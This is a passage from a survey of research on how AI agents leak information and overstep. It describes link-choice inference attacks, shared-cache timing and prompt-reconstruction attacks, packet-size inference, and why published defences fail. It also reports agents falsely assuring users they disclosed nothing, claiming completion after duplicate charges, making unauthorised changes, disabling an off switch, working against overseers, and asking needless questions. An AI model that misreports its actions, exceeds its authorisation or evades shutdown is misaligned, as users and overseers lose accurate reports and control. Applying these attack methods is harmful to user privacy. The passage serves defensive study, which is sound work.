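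These counts may overstate what a shop would learn. The researchers knew each user's irrelevant facts and checked the agent's actions for them, whereas a shop would have to work out which clicks revealed something about the customer.

In a small test with 13 users, telling the agent not to use irrelevant information raised the rate of disclosure from 58.9% to 86.0%, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the facts the agent was supposed to ignore. Removing those facts before the agent saw the request worked better, and raised the share of tasks completed by up to 17.9 percentage points.

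*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2026) uses a cleaner test. An agent learns something private about the user on one website, then does a task on another, where it can choose a general option or one that matches what it learned. For instance, it looks up the user's job in a staff directory and then visits a resource library with separate collections for clinicians, developers and educators, as well as a general one. Any of the collections would complete the task. If the agent opens the one for clinicians, the library's log records a visit that suggests the user is a clinician, although the agent has only fetched a page.

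The user had told the agent not to tell any website about their other accounts or personal details, but agents that knew a secret still chose the option that matched it in 61.1% of sessions. The full experiment covered 20 kinds of secret, six models and 9,760 sessions. In some sessions the agent had no secret, to check whether agents preferred certain options anyway.

In 18.1% of sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it must not share the information, but it still revealed it in 56.7% of those sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing. These agents apparently understood the instruction as a ban on stating the secret and did not see that a click could reveal it. Real websites will rarely offer one option for each possible secret, so the 61.1% figure measures how agents respond to such a page, not how often they would encounter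 one.

### Pages designed to draw out a choice

An attacker can create that situation on purpose. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, published in November 2026, the attacker runs a website and can place a link to it on pages that agents read. The attacker doesn't know the user's question and sees only the requests that reach this website. The website offers links on different topics, the agent follows whichever suits its task, and the next page offers narrower topics.

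In the paper's example, a user asks why flu can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The agent chooses a link about biological mechanisms over one about clinical outcomes, and then a link about immune response over one about how the disease develops. The attacker now knows what the agent is looking into, though the agent has only requested pages.

The researchers first compared six ways an agent's behaviour could signal which of four topics it needed. A random guess would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the most information each signal could carry, how often it appeared, and how often the observer then identified the right topic.

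| Signal | What the observer looks at | Capacity | Signal appeared | Correct when it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which of four links the agent opens | 2 bits | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Presence | Whether the agent requests a page | 1 bit | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Count | How many requests it makes | 2 bits | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| Order | The order in which it opens three pages | 2.6 bits | 94.1% | 67.9% |
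| Size | How much of a file it downloads | 2 bits | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| Timing | How long it waits before a request | 2 bits | 87.3% | 58.6% |

All six beat guessing, but capacity did not predict accuracy well. Order has the highest capacity but came fourth, because agents often rearrange their requests or make several at once. Ordinary delays made timing less accurate, and the size signal was often missing because it requires an agent to download part of a file. Choice was the most accurate and the closest to normal browsing. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong topics, each observed choice carried about 1.6 of its possible 2 bits, while timing carried about 0.4.

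A single choice cannot reveal much. With 16 links instead of four, accuracy fell to 50%, or to 13% if the topics overlapped. Narrowing the options in stages worked better, identifying a target four levels deep 49% of the time, compared with 14% for a single choice among detailed options. The finer distinctions were harder to infer. If every stage had been as accurate as the first, the staged approach would have succeeded about 77% of the time.

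### Reconstructing questions and profiles

The main experiment used four agents (Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research), each with the three models named above. The agents responded to 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 378 turns of dialogue from a public dataset with 26 invented users. They browsed a saved copy of part of the web, so every agent saw the same pages.

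Another model used the links that an agent chose to write out what the user had probably asked. Software then listed the concepts in this reconstructed question, and the researchers compared them with concepts from the real one. For the dialogues, they also compared an inferred profile of the user with the recorded facts.

They scored both comparisons with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the observer's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of the true facts that the observer found. With P for precision and R for recall,

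F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high, so an observer can't do well by guessing everything or by making one safe guess. In an example from the paper, a user has four recorded facts and the observer guesses five. Three guesses are right, one gets half credit ("technical degree" for a degree in computer science), and one is wrong. Precision is 3.5/5 = 0.70, recall is 3.5/4 = 0.875, and F1 is about 0.78.

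The average F1 was 0.89 for the StackExchange questions and 0.80 for the user profiles. The attacker needed only about six probes per question. These scores measure the recovery of topics and facts, not the user's exact words. The attacker was less accurate at identifying what the user wanted to do with a topic, such as compare options or get a recommendation, and got this right for 70% of the StackExchange questions.

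The averages also exclude cases in which the agent never followed the planted link or left no usable trail, which made up 6% of the StackExchange questions and 17% of the dialogue turns. With these failures counted as zero, the scores for Codex with GPT-5.5 were 0.81 for the questions and 0.80 for the dialogues. The scores fell to 0.10 and 0.09 when the researchers replaced the agent's real choices with random ones. This control is the study's best evidence that the information came from the choices and not from a model's guesses about what people tend to ask.

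Results varied a lot by topic. In the StackExchange set, F1 was 0.93 for finance questions but 0.63 for technology questions. With the same agent, some profiles scored zero and others scored above 0.9.

The researchers also ran Jeong and colleagues' method on the same tasks. It recovered only broad categories, with an F1 of 0.73 for the StackExchange questions and 0.08 for the dialogues. Comparing these scores with 0.89 and 0.80 isn't quite fair to either method, because Jeong and colleagues' method is designed to recover less detail but has access to traffic to every site.

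The attack depends on the agent reaching a page with the attacker's link. The researchers put the link on 2,600 pages that agents had opened early in trial runs, but a real attacker would have to get it onto pages that a particular user's agent happens to read. The high scores therefore show what an agent gives away once it reaches such a page. The experiment did not measure how often an agent would reach one. The tasks were also research questions, which give an agent a reason to follow references. An agent fixing code on a user's machine might have much less reason to.

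### Why four defences made little difference

The researchers tested four published defences, and none lowered the average F1 by more than 0.03. Spotlighting marks web text as untrusted so that the model won't treat it as an instruction. Firewalls removes suspicious text from incoming pages and unnecessary private data from outgoing requests. Task Shield checks whether each tool call contributes to the user's task. This attack does not need the agent to obey a suspicious command, the request contains no private data, and following a relevant link does contribute to the task.

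The fourth and most rigorous defence is Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It labels all the data an agent handles as public or confidential and as trusted or untrusted. Fixed rules then determine whether a tool call may go ahead. With suitable rules, Fides stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Waghmare and Sufi also used.

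Its formal guarantee combines rules about which actions may occur with a property called explicit secrecy. This property covers private data that a program copies into something an outsider can see, but not private data that affects which action the program takes, while noninterference would forbid both kinds of leak. For example, an agent that puts a diagnosis in a web address creates an explicit flow. If it opens one page for patients with the diagnosis and another for everyone else, the diagnosis affects only the choice of page.

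Costa and colleagues note that a web search may have publicly observable effects, such as updating a site's analytics. Stricter rules could block every web request once an agent holds confidential data. But a research agent holds the user's question from the start, so if that question is confidential, the agent could never look anything up.

The researchers had to adapt all four defences to their own agents, which they acknowledge may have changed how well the defences worked. Three of the four were designed mainly to stop injected instructions, and may still do that despite failing here.

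### Fetching the same pages whatever the user asked

The researchers' defence makes the agent's requests depend less on its private context. When the agent reads an outside page, the software fetches everything the page links to, whatever the user asked. The agent then chooses among the local copies, so the website can't see which one it picks. If the agent needs a page that isn't among them, the software fetches it together with randomly selected others, in random order.

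| | Questions, no defence | Questions, with defence | Profiles, no defence | Profiles, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

F1 fell to 0.39 for both, entirely because of lower precision. (The researchers averaged F1 over individual cases, so it can't be calculated exactly from average precision and recall.) The attacker's guesses still include the true facts, but with more than two wrong guesses for each right one. That may not be enough protection for some secrets, since an employer could still learn that a worker has one of three illnesses.

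The defence more than quadrupled the number of pages fetched per StackExchange question, from 6.5 to 27.9. The model spent 285 seconds on each question, up from 224, and used about 30% more tokens. Websites also have to serve and log pages that nobody needed.

The published test reused the earlier attack rather than one redesigned to get around the defence. An attacker who could tell that many sessions came from the same user might do better, because the random pages would change each time while the user's real interests kept coming back. Fetching every link would also trigger any badly designed link that deletes something, even though the agent never chose to follow it.

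## Experiments on timing and shared caches

Parties other than the websites an agent visits can also see traces of what it reads. AI services cache recent work to answer similar requests faster, so anyone who can time a later request may learn that somebody made a similar one earlier. The size and timing of network packets also remain visible when traffic is encrypted. Researchers have measured both kinds of trace on commercial AI services, and several companies have changed their systems as a result.

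### How a cache turns a read into a write

A shared cache turns Alice's read into a write, because it stores a copy that makes Bob's next read faster, as in the noninterference example. How reliably Bob can notice this depends on the response times. In an invented example, a server takes an average of 400 milliseconds to answer a new question and 250 if the answer is already in its cache. After Alice asks about a clinic, Bob asks the same question and times the answer. If it arrives in less than 325 milliseconds, halfway between the two averages, he takes that as a sign that someone has already asked.

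Response times vary, so Bob will make mistakes. If the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, he correctly flags 93% of cached answers and wrongly flags 7% of uncached ones. The difference between the two rates, about 0.87, is the advantage of his test. Advantage ranges from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. But if only one in 100 of the questions Bob tries is in the cache, only about one in eight of the answers he flags comes from the cache.

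Bob can't improve his accuracy by asking again, because his first attempt put the answer in the cache. His test was a write too.

Language models have a cache of their own. For each token of a prompt, a model computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. As *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains, the same opening text always produces the same keys and values, so servers store and reuse them for any later prompt that starts the same way. In the simplest shared design, the server does this regardless of who sent the prompts. Reuse saves computation, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner.

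Shared caches affect read-only tool calls because a tool's result becomes part of the next prompt. When an agent reads a local file, the file's text usually goes to the company that runs the model. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers say they keep cached text for about five minutes to 24 hours. If other customers share the cache, they may be able to detect the file read, even though the read itself made no web request.

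They would have to reproduce the whole prompt up to that point, including the user's request. The beginning is easy to reproduce because agents start with long public instructions. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 published openings from three coding agents and found that each contained at least 1,559 tokens that were identical on every run.

### Audits of commercial services

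Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 AI providers in September and October 2024. To test whether customers shared a cache, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account. They then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from a second account, measured how long the first token of the answer took to arrive, and compared these times with those for entirely new prompts. Because the letters were random, no other customer could have put them in the cache by chance.

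They collected 250 times of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F_hit(t) be the share of possibly cached prompts that the service answered within time t, and let F_miss(t) be the same share for new prompts. The test finds the largest gap over all values of t:

D = max [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

D is also the advantage of the best possible threshold, so in Bob's case it is about 0.87. Gu and colleagues counted a result as caching only if chance would produce such a large gap less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 response times of each kind, a D just under 0.3 meets that standard. The audit can therefore show that customers share a cache even if a single response time is weak evidence.

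The researchers detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven shared a cache among all their customers, including OpenAI for a model that turns text into numbers for search. Anthropic shared caches only within an organisation, as did OpenAI for its chat model, and both matched their documentation. The test can miss caching, since the researchers found no difference in timing at DeepSeek even though its responses reported cache hits.

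Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the affected providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its search model before the paper came out.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) ran a similar audit in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that used OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly. Sharing appeared when the same requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. OpenRouter used its own credentials by default, so each provider treated all OpenRouter customers as one. The evidence of sharing was strong for Groq and Fireworks but weak for OpenAI, where reuse was reported for only 4.8% of requests, far below Fahey's 50% threshold for detection. Customers who supplied their own provider credentials had separate caches.

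Sun and colleagues tested for cache sharing without timing responses, because many services report how many tokens of a prompt came from the cache. In their test, account A sent a long random prompt, account B sent the same one, A repeated it, and B sent an unrelated one. When they connected five open-source forwarding programs to OpenAI with a shared credential, the reported counts were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 every time, so B's first request had reused text that only A had sent.

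They also tested popular models on OpenRouter in summer 2026. Of 28 models, 12 had at least one route on which accounts shared a cache, one showed no sharing on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested. These figures don't measure the share of ordinary requests that were exposed. The researchers controlled both accounts in all three audits, so the results show that one customer could detect another's prompt, but not how often anyone has done so.

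### From recognising a text to reconstructing it

Bob's test only works on a text he already has, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, reconstructed other users' prompts one token at a time on servers with a shared key-value cache. Their attack, PromptPeek, guesses the next token, checks whether the longer text is cached, and repeats. It relies on servers that give priority to requests with the longest cached opening. A guess is identified as correct when its reply arrives before the replies to the attacker's dummy requests.

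Gu and colleagues could not carry out such an attack on commercial services because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and a single wrong guess invalidates every later guess. Each guess also enters the cache, where it can be mistaken for the victim's text. Sun and colleagues addressed this last problem by running a parallel series of requests that contained only their own guesses and comparing the two series. On one commercial route, they recovered eight words that they had planted from a second account. Each word was one of four known options, so they recovered 16 bits in total.

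That took 258 requests, including controls. With 2,048 possible words at each position, the same method would need 98,370. Two attempts with eight options per word ended without an answer because, in each, one comparison request failed to find the cached text.

An attacker with a short list of candidate texts can often tell which one a program read without reconstructing it. Sun and Xiao set up a program that answered questions by looking up passages in a collection of 48 Wikipedia articles. The attacker knew when the user had asked a question and tried to tell which of four passages the program had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an otherwise idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% for a random guess. The program only read from its own collection and passed the text to the model.

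### Whether other users' traffic hides the signal

On a busy server, other users' requests delay responses unpredictably. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this effect on a server with real users, using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen cached response is faster than a randomly chosen uncached one. A value of 0.5 means that timing is no better than guessing at telling them apart. AUROC was 0.650 under ordinary traffic and fell to 0.531 when added requests overlapped the test about 61% of the time. It rose slightly, to 0.574, when the overlap was almost constant.

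Abu Bakar concludes that tests on quiet servers can overstate how reliable an attack is, but does not claim that busy servers are safe. Sun and Xiao found a signal that remains detectable despite the noise. Servers typically process requests in steps, each with a token limit. When cached text reduces the work for one request, every request waiting behind that one moves forward. The attacker sends some requests just before and after the test request and counts the steps in which they finish, rather than timing any one of them.

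They replayed a record of real traffic on their own server at up to half its capacity. Counting steps gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more, while the test request's own response time gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a text of 1,024 tokens. Load can therefore hide the response-time signal that Abu Bakar measured without hiding the step count.

The attack has limits. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, partly because the server had already discarded the text. With four servers taking requests in turn, a single test rarely reached the one that had cached the text, and the advantage was at most 0.11. As in Bob's case, a positive result is also less reliable when the text is rare. The researchers estimate that if one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, a positive result may be right only 14% of the time. The attack also requires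 customers to share a cache, which the large commercial services now mostly prevent unless a forwarding service merges their accounts.

### What encrypted packets reveal

A network operator can infer information about an AI service's encrypted answers without a shared cache. Encryption hides the text of a message but adds only a fixed amount to its length, and AI services often send an answer a few tokens at a time as the model produces it. The operator can therefore see a sequence of packet sizes and delays that depends on the answer. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Weiss and colleagues used packet lengths to reconstruct 29% of assistants' responses and infer the topic of 55%.

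In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one chosen topic. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and delays and scored them by AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of recall and is 100% for a perfect classifier. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models and 71% for the most resistant one.

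McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic, an observer could find 20% of these conversations with 100% precision (no false alarms) for the same 17 models. This projection is fragile because the test sample contained only about 2,340 unrelated questions. For several models, precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the conversations, and a single false alarm in that sample would produce exactly that drop. Finding no false alarms in such a small sample is compatible with a true rate of 0.1%, at which about 98% of the flagged conversations would be unrelated to the topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about the projection.

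Agents leave more distinctive traffic patterns than chatbots because they pause to use tools. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded one burst of traffic when an agent retrieved web search results and another when it summarized them. Their classifier was 94.1% accurate at identifying which of five kinds of activity an agent was carrying out, and 86.7% accurate at identifying which of 50 known agents it was.

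Zhang and colleagues then inferred users' occupations from the agents they used. For simulated users, the right category out of 12 was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time in jobs with a lot of exposure to AI, and 58.9% of the time across all occupations. For 49 real people, the success rate was 69.1%, based on which agents they preferred. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers traffic analysis as a way for companies to find unapproved agents. According to the paper, these attacks require a recording point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and they still give only a probable answer. The researchers generated the traffic they analysed, so their accuracy figures don't measure how many network operators analyse traffic this way.

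### Remedies and what they cost

The table lists the main remedies. The first five rows concern shared caches, and the last three concern packets.

| Remedy | Cost | Leakage measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each customer | 2.3 to 3.1 times the modelled cost for agents with long public openings | Fahey found no sharing at three providers |
| Sharing only the public opening | 1.7% to 2.5% more than full sharing | No private tokens shared in a replay |
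| Delaying cached answers to look uncached | Customers lose the speed-up | Advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Random delays that vary by about 20 milliseconds | Slightly less predictable answers | Advantage of about 0.99 for texts of 1,024 tokens or more |
| Random delays averaging 0.15 to 4.9 seconds | Much slower answers | Advantage of 0.1 |
| Random padding in each packet | Extra data | AUPRC down from 97.5% to 92.9% |
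| Sending five tokens at a time | Text appears in larger pieces | AUPRC down from 98.2% to 94.8% |
| Adding dummy packets | Two to three times the traffic | AUPRC down from 98.1% to 93.3% |

The packet figures come from McDonald and Bar Or, who chose a model that was particularly hard to protect. For most of the other models they tested, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after hearing of the results. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably makes the attack impractical for now, though better classifiers could change that.

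Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit of sharing a cache is lost when users have separate ones. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the benefits, since different people seldom send prompts with long identical openings. *CachePrune* (2026) reports that separate caches lose most of them. Much of the difference probably comes from agents, because everyone who uses the same agent sends the same few thousand tokens of instructions first.

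Delaying only the cached answer fails because the requests behind it still move forward, and Sun and Xiao detected the signal from those requests. Some defences also add a new trace. For example, *CacheSolidarity* (2026) proposes a system that lets a second customer reuse a text once, then flags the text to limit further reuse. Sun and Xiao could detect the first reuse with an advantage of 0.98 and the flag with an advantage of at least 0.97.

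They also proved that no clever scheduling can avoid the trade-off. Let ε be the largest advantage that any customer within normal rate limits can achieve, let k be the number of other customers who have sent a text, and let R be the most that a customer could possibly gain, such as the longest wait before a timeout. Then

average gain from sharing the text ≤ R · k · ε

If R is one second, ten others have sent the text and ε is 0.01, sharing can save a customer at most 0.1 seconds on average. If ε is 0, sharing saves no time. The provider can still benefit from doing less work, but customers can't get faster answers from each other's reads without learning something about those reads.

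Sharing only the public opening of each request limits this trade-off to the text where it does the least harm. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests with the cache split where private text began. Customers could still learn that somebody was using a popular agent, but not what that agent had read. The scheme depends on someone marking the boundary correctly, and it treats tool results as private by default.

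## Experiments on agents that change more than they were asked to

An agent that only reads can still leak information through caches, timing and its choice of links. Other experiments test whether agents change things they should have left alone, for example by breaking a vase, emailing the wrong customer or charging a card twice. Researchers first tested impact penalties in simple simulated worlds, and later tested language-model agents with office tools. The office tests count changes to the simulated data but don't measure what an outsider might learn from a read.

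### Grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared their baselines and deviation measures in four small grid worlds. Two were the sushi restaurant and the vase on a conveyor belt. In the third, the agent must push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. In the fourth, the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reaches its goal.

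They trained an agent for 10,000 episodes with each penalty and scored it on a measure, hidden from the agent, of what the designer wanted. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the bad behaviour. The simplest deviation measure, "unreachability" in the table, is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state.

| World | Bad behaviour | Penalties that led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking a customer's dish off the belt | Relative reachability and attainable utility, with the starting-state baseline |
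| Vase | Saving the vase for a reward, then putting it back on the belt | Most penalties with the inaction baseline |
| Box | Pushing the box into the corner | Unreachability, with every baseline |
| Off switch | Disabling the switch | Relative reachability and attainable utility, if they counted only losses and used the inaction baseline |

Relative reachability and attainable utility both did well in the first three worlds with the stepwise baseline. The experiment did not test that baseline on the off switch. Unreachability passed the sushi test only because its penalty had no influence on the agent. The agent could never get back to the starting state, so the penalty was always at the maximum.

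An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so a badly designed penalty was worse than no penalty in those worlds. Penalties that used either inaction baseline raised the sushi score to nearly 1. The benefit was larger in the box world, where the agent scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with the penalties that worked.

The test conditions were easier than those in real use. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on the hidden measure, a measure that a real designer would not have. Their software also tracked whether the agent could get from each state to every other, and used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Neither technique is practical for an agent with a real mailbox.

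### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a much larger test and warned that impact measures needed more research before they would work in big, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect its reward, so any disturbance to them is a side effect.

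In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. They generated a single auxiliary goal automatically by training a neural network to compress what a randomly moving agent saw into one number. The goal was to make that number as high as possible. They measured side effects by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent.

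The table compares the penalised agent with one that the researchers trained by the same method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% of the unpenalised agent's | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

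The size of the benefit probably depends on the levels used. When the researchers repeated the first task on newly generated levels with the same settings, just over half of the side effects remained. In the main comparison, they also tested the agents on their training levels. A high enough penalty weight made the agent stop moving.

A cruder penalty, for any cell that differed from its starting value, prevented more damage on two of the tasks. But an agent given this penalty usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random, because it was penalised for changes it had not caused.

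SafeLife includes one way for an agent to affect the world just by being there. Cells next to the agent cannot appear or die, so it can disturb a moving pattern by approaching it. The agent sees only the area around itself, so going to look at another part of the grid can cause a side effect that counts against it.

### Penalties for language-model agents

These agents were small programs trained by trial and error, without language models or tools. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati adapt impact penalties to language-model agents. Several weaker models or simple rules score each action an agent proposes. The penalty depends on how far those scores differ from the scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. They tested the method on a coding agent that deliberately worked against its overseers and in a set of games that record ethical violations.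 In both tests, the rate of violations stayed close to the chosen target.

Their method raises the penalty weight after it observes a harmful outcome. A leak that nobody noticed would not raise it.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses logs of past runs to build a filter that limits the chance of an irreversible action, such as deleting a database or wiring a payment, before the task ends. The approach is related but doesn't use an impact penalty.

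### Unrequested changes in office tasks

Most recent experiments list what the user allowed and check whether the agent did anything else, rather than trying to measure impact in general. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with SABENCH, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contains one of four traps.

| Trap | Example request | Unauthorised action | Runs with a violation |
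|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email | Forwarding one of two emails with that subject without asking which | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | Also commenting on a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request for a packet | Replying to a similar email from someone else | 7.8% |
| Cascade | Move a review meeting to 11am | Sending unrequested invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

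SABENCH detects violations without a language model as a judge. For each task, its designers listed the changes the user authorised. A program extracts every successful write from the record of the agent's tool calls and flags any not on the list. For ambiguous tasks the list is empty, so any write before the agent asks a question is a violation. The program then repeats the writes on a fresh copy of the starting data to check whether the agent completed the task.

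The researchers ran 11 models once on each task, for a total of 2,211 runs. The agent achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. In about half of the runs with an unauthorised change, somebody outside the workspace could see the change.

Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Across all 11 models, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. But Gemini was sometimes too cautious, asking unnecessary questions in 17.3% of its unambiguous tasks, the highest rate of any model.

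The paper reports that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, but this figure is misleading because it includes ambiguous tasks. These have no goal conditions, so SABENCH counts every attempt at them as successful, even when the agent guesses. They account for 192 of the 252 "successful" runs with a violation. Without them, the figure is 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often an agent completes its task but also makes a change nobody asked for.

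SABENCH is also somewhat strict. Three people who had not seen its verdicts reviewed 106 actions and reached a clear majority on 78. The majority verdict matched SABENCH's on 72 of those. SABENCH had flagged the other six, but most reviewers considered them authorised. Counting only changes visible to outsiders lowers the overall violation rate to 7.6% but widens the gap between Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro to a factor of 5.8.

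The researchers gave three models simple instructions to ask before changing anything the user had not named or sending anything outside the workspace. On 115 of the riskier tasks, these instructions reduced violations by 52% to 71% but lowered the success rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. Nobody answers the agent's questions in this test, so the success rate would probably fall less with a real user who replied.

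### Whether models use effect labels

If models overstep because they don't know what a tool does, labelling the tools might help. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on simulated office tasks. They wanted it to ask before taking an irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting an event.

In 498 office tasks, the model took 94 irreversible actions without asking before training and almost none after it. The researchers then gave the model a simulated shop with tools it had never seen, where the irreversible actions were buying, cancelling and refunding.

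| Version of the model | Unconfirmed irreversible actions in 547 shop tasks | Shop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 74% |
| Trained without effect labels | 24 | 83% |
| Trained with effect labels and varied tool names | 19 | 84% |

Office training made the model better at shopping but less careful about it. The model had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools, but not before irreversible actions in general. Three other small models showed the same pattern: each took one or two unconfirmed actions before training and between six and 45 afterwards.

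To make the general rule easier to learn, the researchers wrote each tool's effect label into its description and renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated training examples. Unconfirmed actions fell from 24 to 19, but the drop was not statistically significant, and 19 was still more than twice the original model's count. The share of purchases handled correctly rose from 32% to 50%, but there were only 28 purchase tasks. The researchers introduced the labels and the renaming together, so the experiment cannot show which caused any improvement.

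*CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) also tested labels without any training. It added the Model Context Protocol's hints to the descriptions of 128 simulated functions and ran eight models on 800 conversations each, with and without the hints. The hints did not significantly change how many conversations any model completed. With the hints, three models took fewer irreversible actions beyond those requested, and five took more.

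The two studies suggest that putting a label in a tool's description does little to restrain a model, although the models were not told to use the hints, and an explicit instruction might have made a difference. Client software can still use the label to decide when to ask the user.

### Repeating an action after an uncertain failure

An agent can also do too much by carrying out a requested action twice. Suppose an agent charges a customer's card and the request times out. The charge may have failed, or it may have gone through and the confirmation was lost. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice, but if it gives up, the bill may go unpaid.

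Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, that fail in controlled ways. Li tested nine models on them in a total of 25,930 runs and recorded every action the services carried out. The table shows how often six of the stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated an action.

| What happened | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
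|---|---|---|
| The service acted but its confirmation was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service acted but reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| The request was delayed and took effect later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

These models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again. That works if only the confirmation was lost. If the original request is still on its way, the check correctly finds nothing, the agent sends a second request, and both take effect.

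Li proved that no amount of checking can guarantee that an agent finishes a job without ever doing it twice. Suppose an agent always finishes the job when its first request is lost. It must then send a second request at some point. Now suppose the first request was only delayed, and takes effect after the agent sends the second. Until then, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the first request had been lost, so it still sends the second and the action happens twice. Waiting would prevent this only if the agent knew the longest possible delay.

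In one experiment, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. When the software waited an hour before checking, 84% of runs finished the task without a duplicate, and the average run took about 50 minutes of simulated time.

An idempotency key works better. The agent sends this unique identifier with a request, and the service carries out each key's request at most once. When Li allowed keys on every action that needed one, the agents used them in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. With the same long delays, 92% of runs finished without a duplicate, in less than a minute on average.

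These results suggest that the label "idempotent" is useful if it is true. The stronger models caused no duplicates with actions that are naturally safe to repeat, such as setting a value to what it already is. But the label is a hint in the Model Context Protocol, and if it is wrong, a client that relies on it to retry automatically will repeat actions whose confirmations were lost, creating duplicates before it reports the failure to the model. When Li tested automatic retries on all actions, whether or not they were safe to repeat, the share of runs that finished without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%.

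A single label for a tool can also leave out a condition that determines whether an action is safe to repeat. Charging a card is safe to repeat if the second request carries the same key as the first, but not if the first had no key. In Li's tests with delayed requests, agents that reused the original key caused no duplicates in 432 attempts. When the first request had no key, 68% of the 56 retries caused a duplicate.

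The lookups were read-only, but they affected what the agents did. The stronger models duplicated 28% to 31% of non-repeatable actions when they could look up the result, and 13% when they couldn't. Without a lookup, they usually consulted a human operator, who knew what had happened, but when they had one, they relied on a result that could not yet include the delayed request. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the user would have had little reason to check.

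### What the tests count as an effect

These four studies of language-model agents count different kinds of writes, and none measures what a read discloses or what trace it leaves.

| Study | What counts against the agent | How it treats reads |
|---|---|---|
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* (SABENCH) | Changes the user did not authorise | Ignores them |
| Kovalenko and Redchych, office and shop | Unconfirmed irreversible actions, repeated writes, changes to unrelated data, and writes without a prior read | Counts unnecessary ones as waste |
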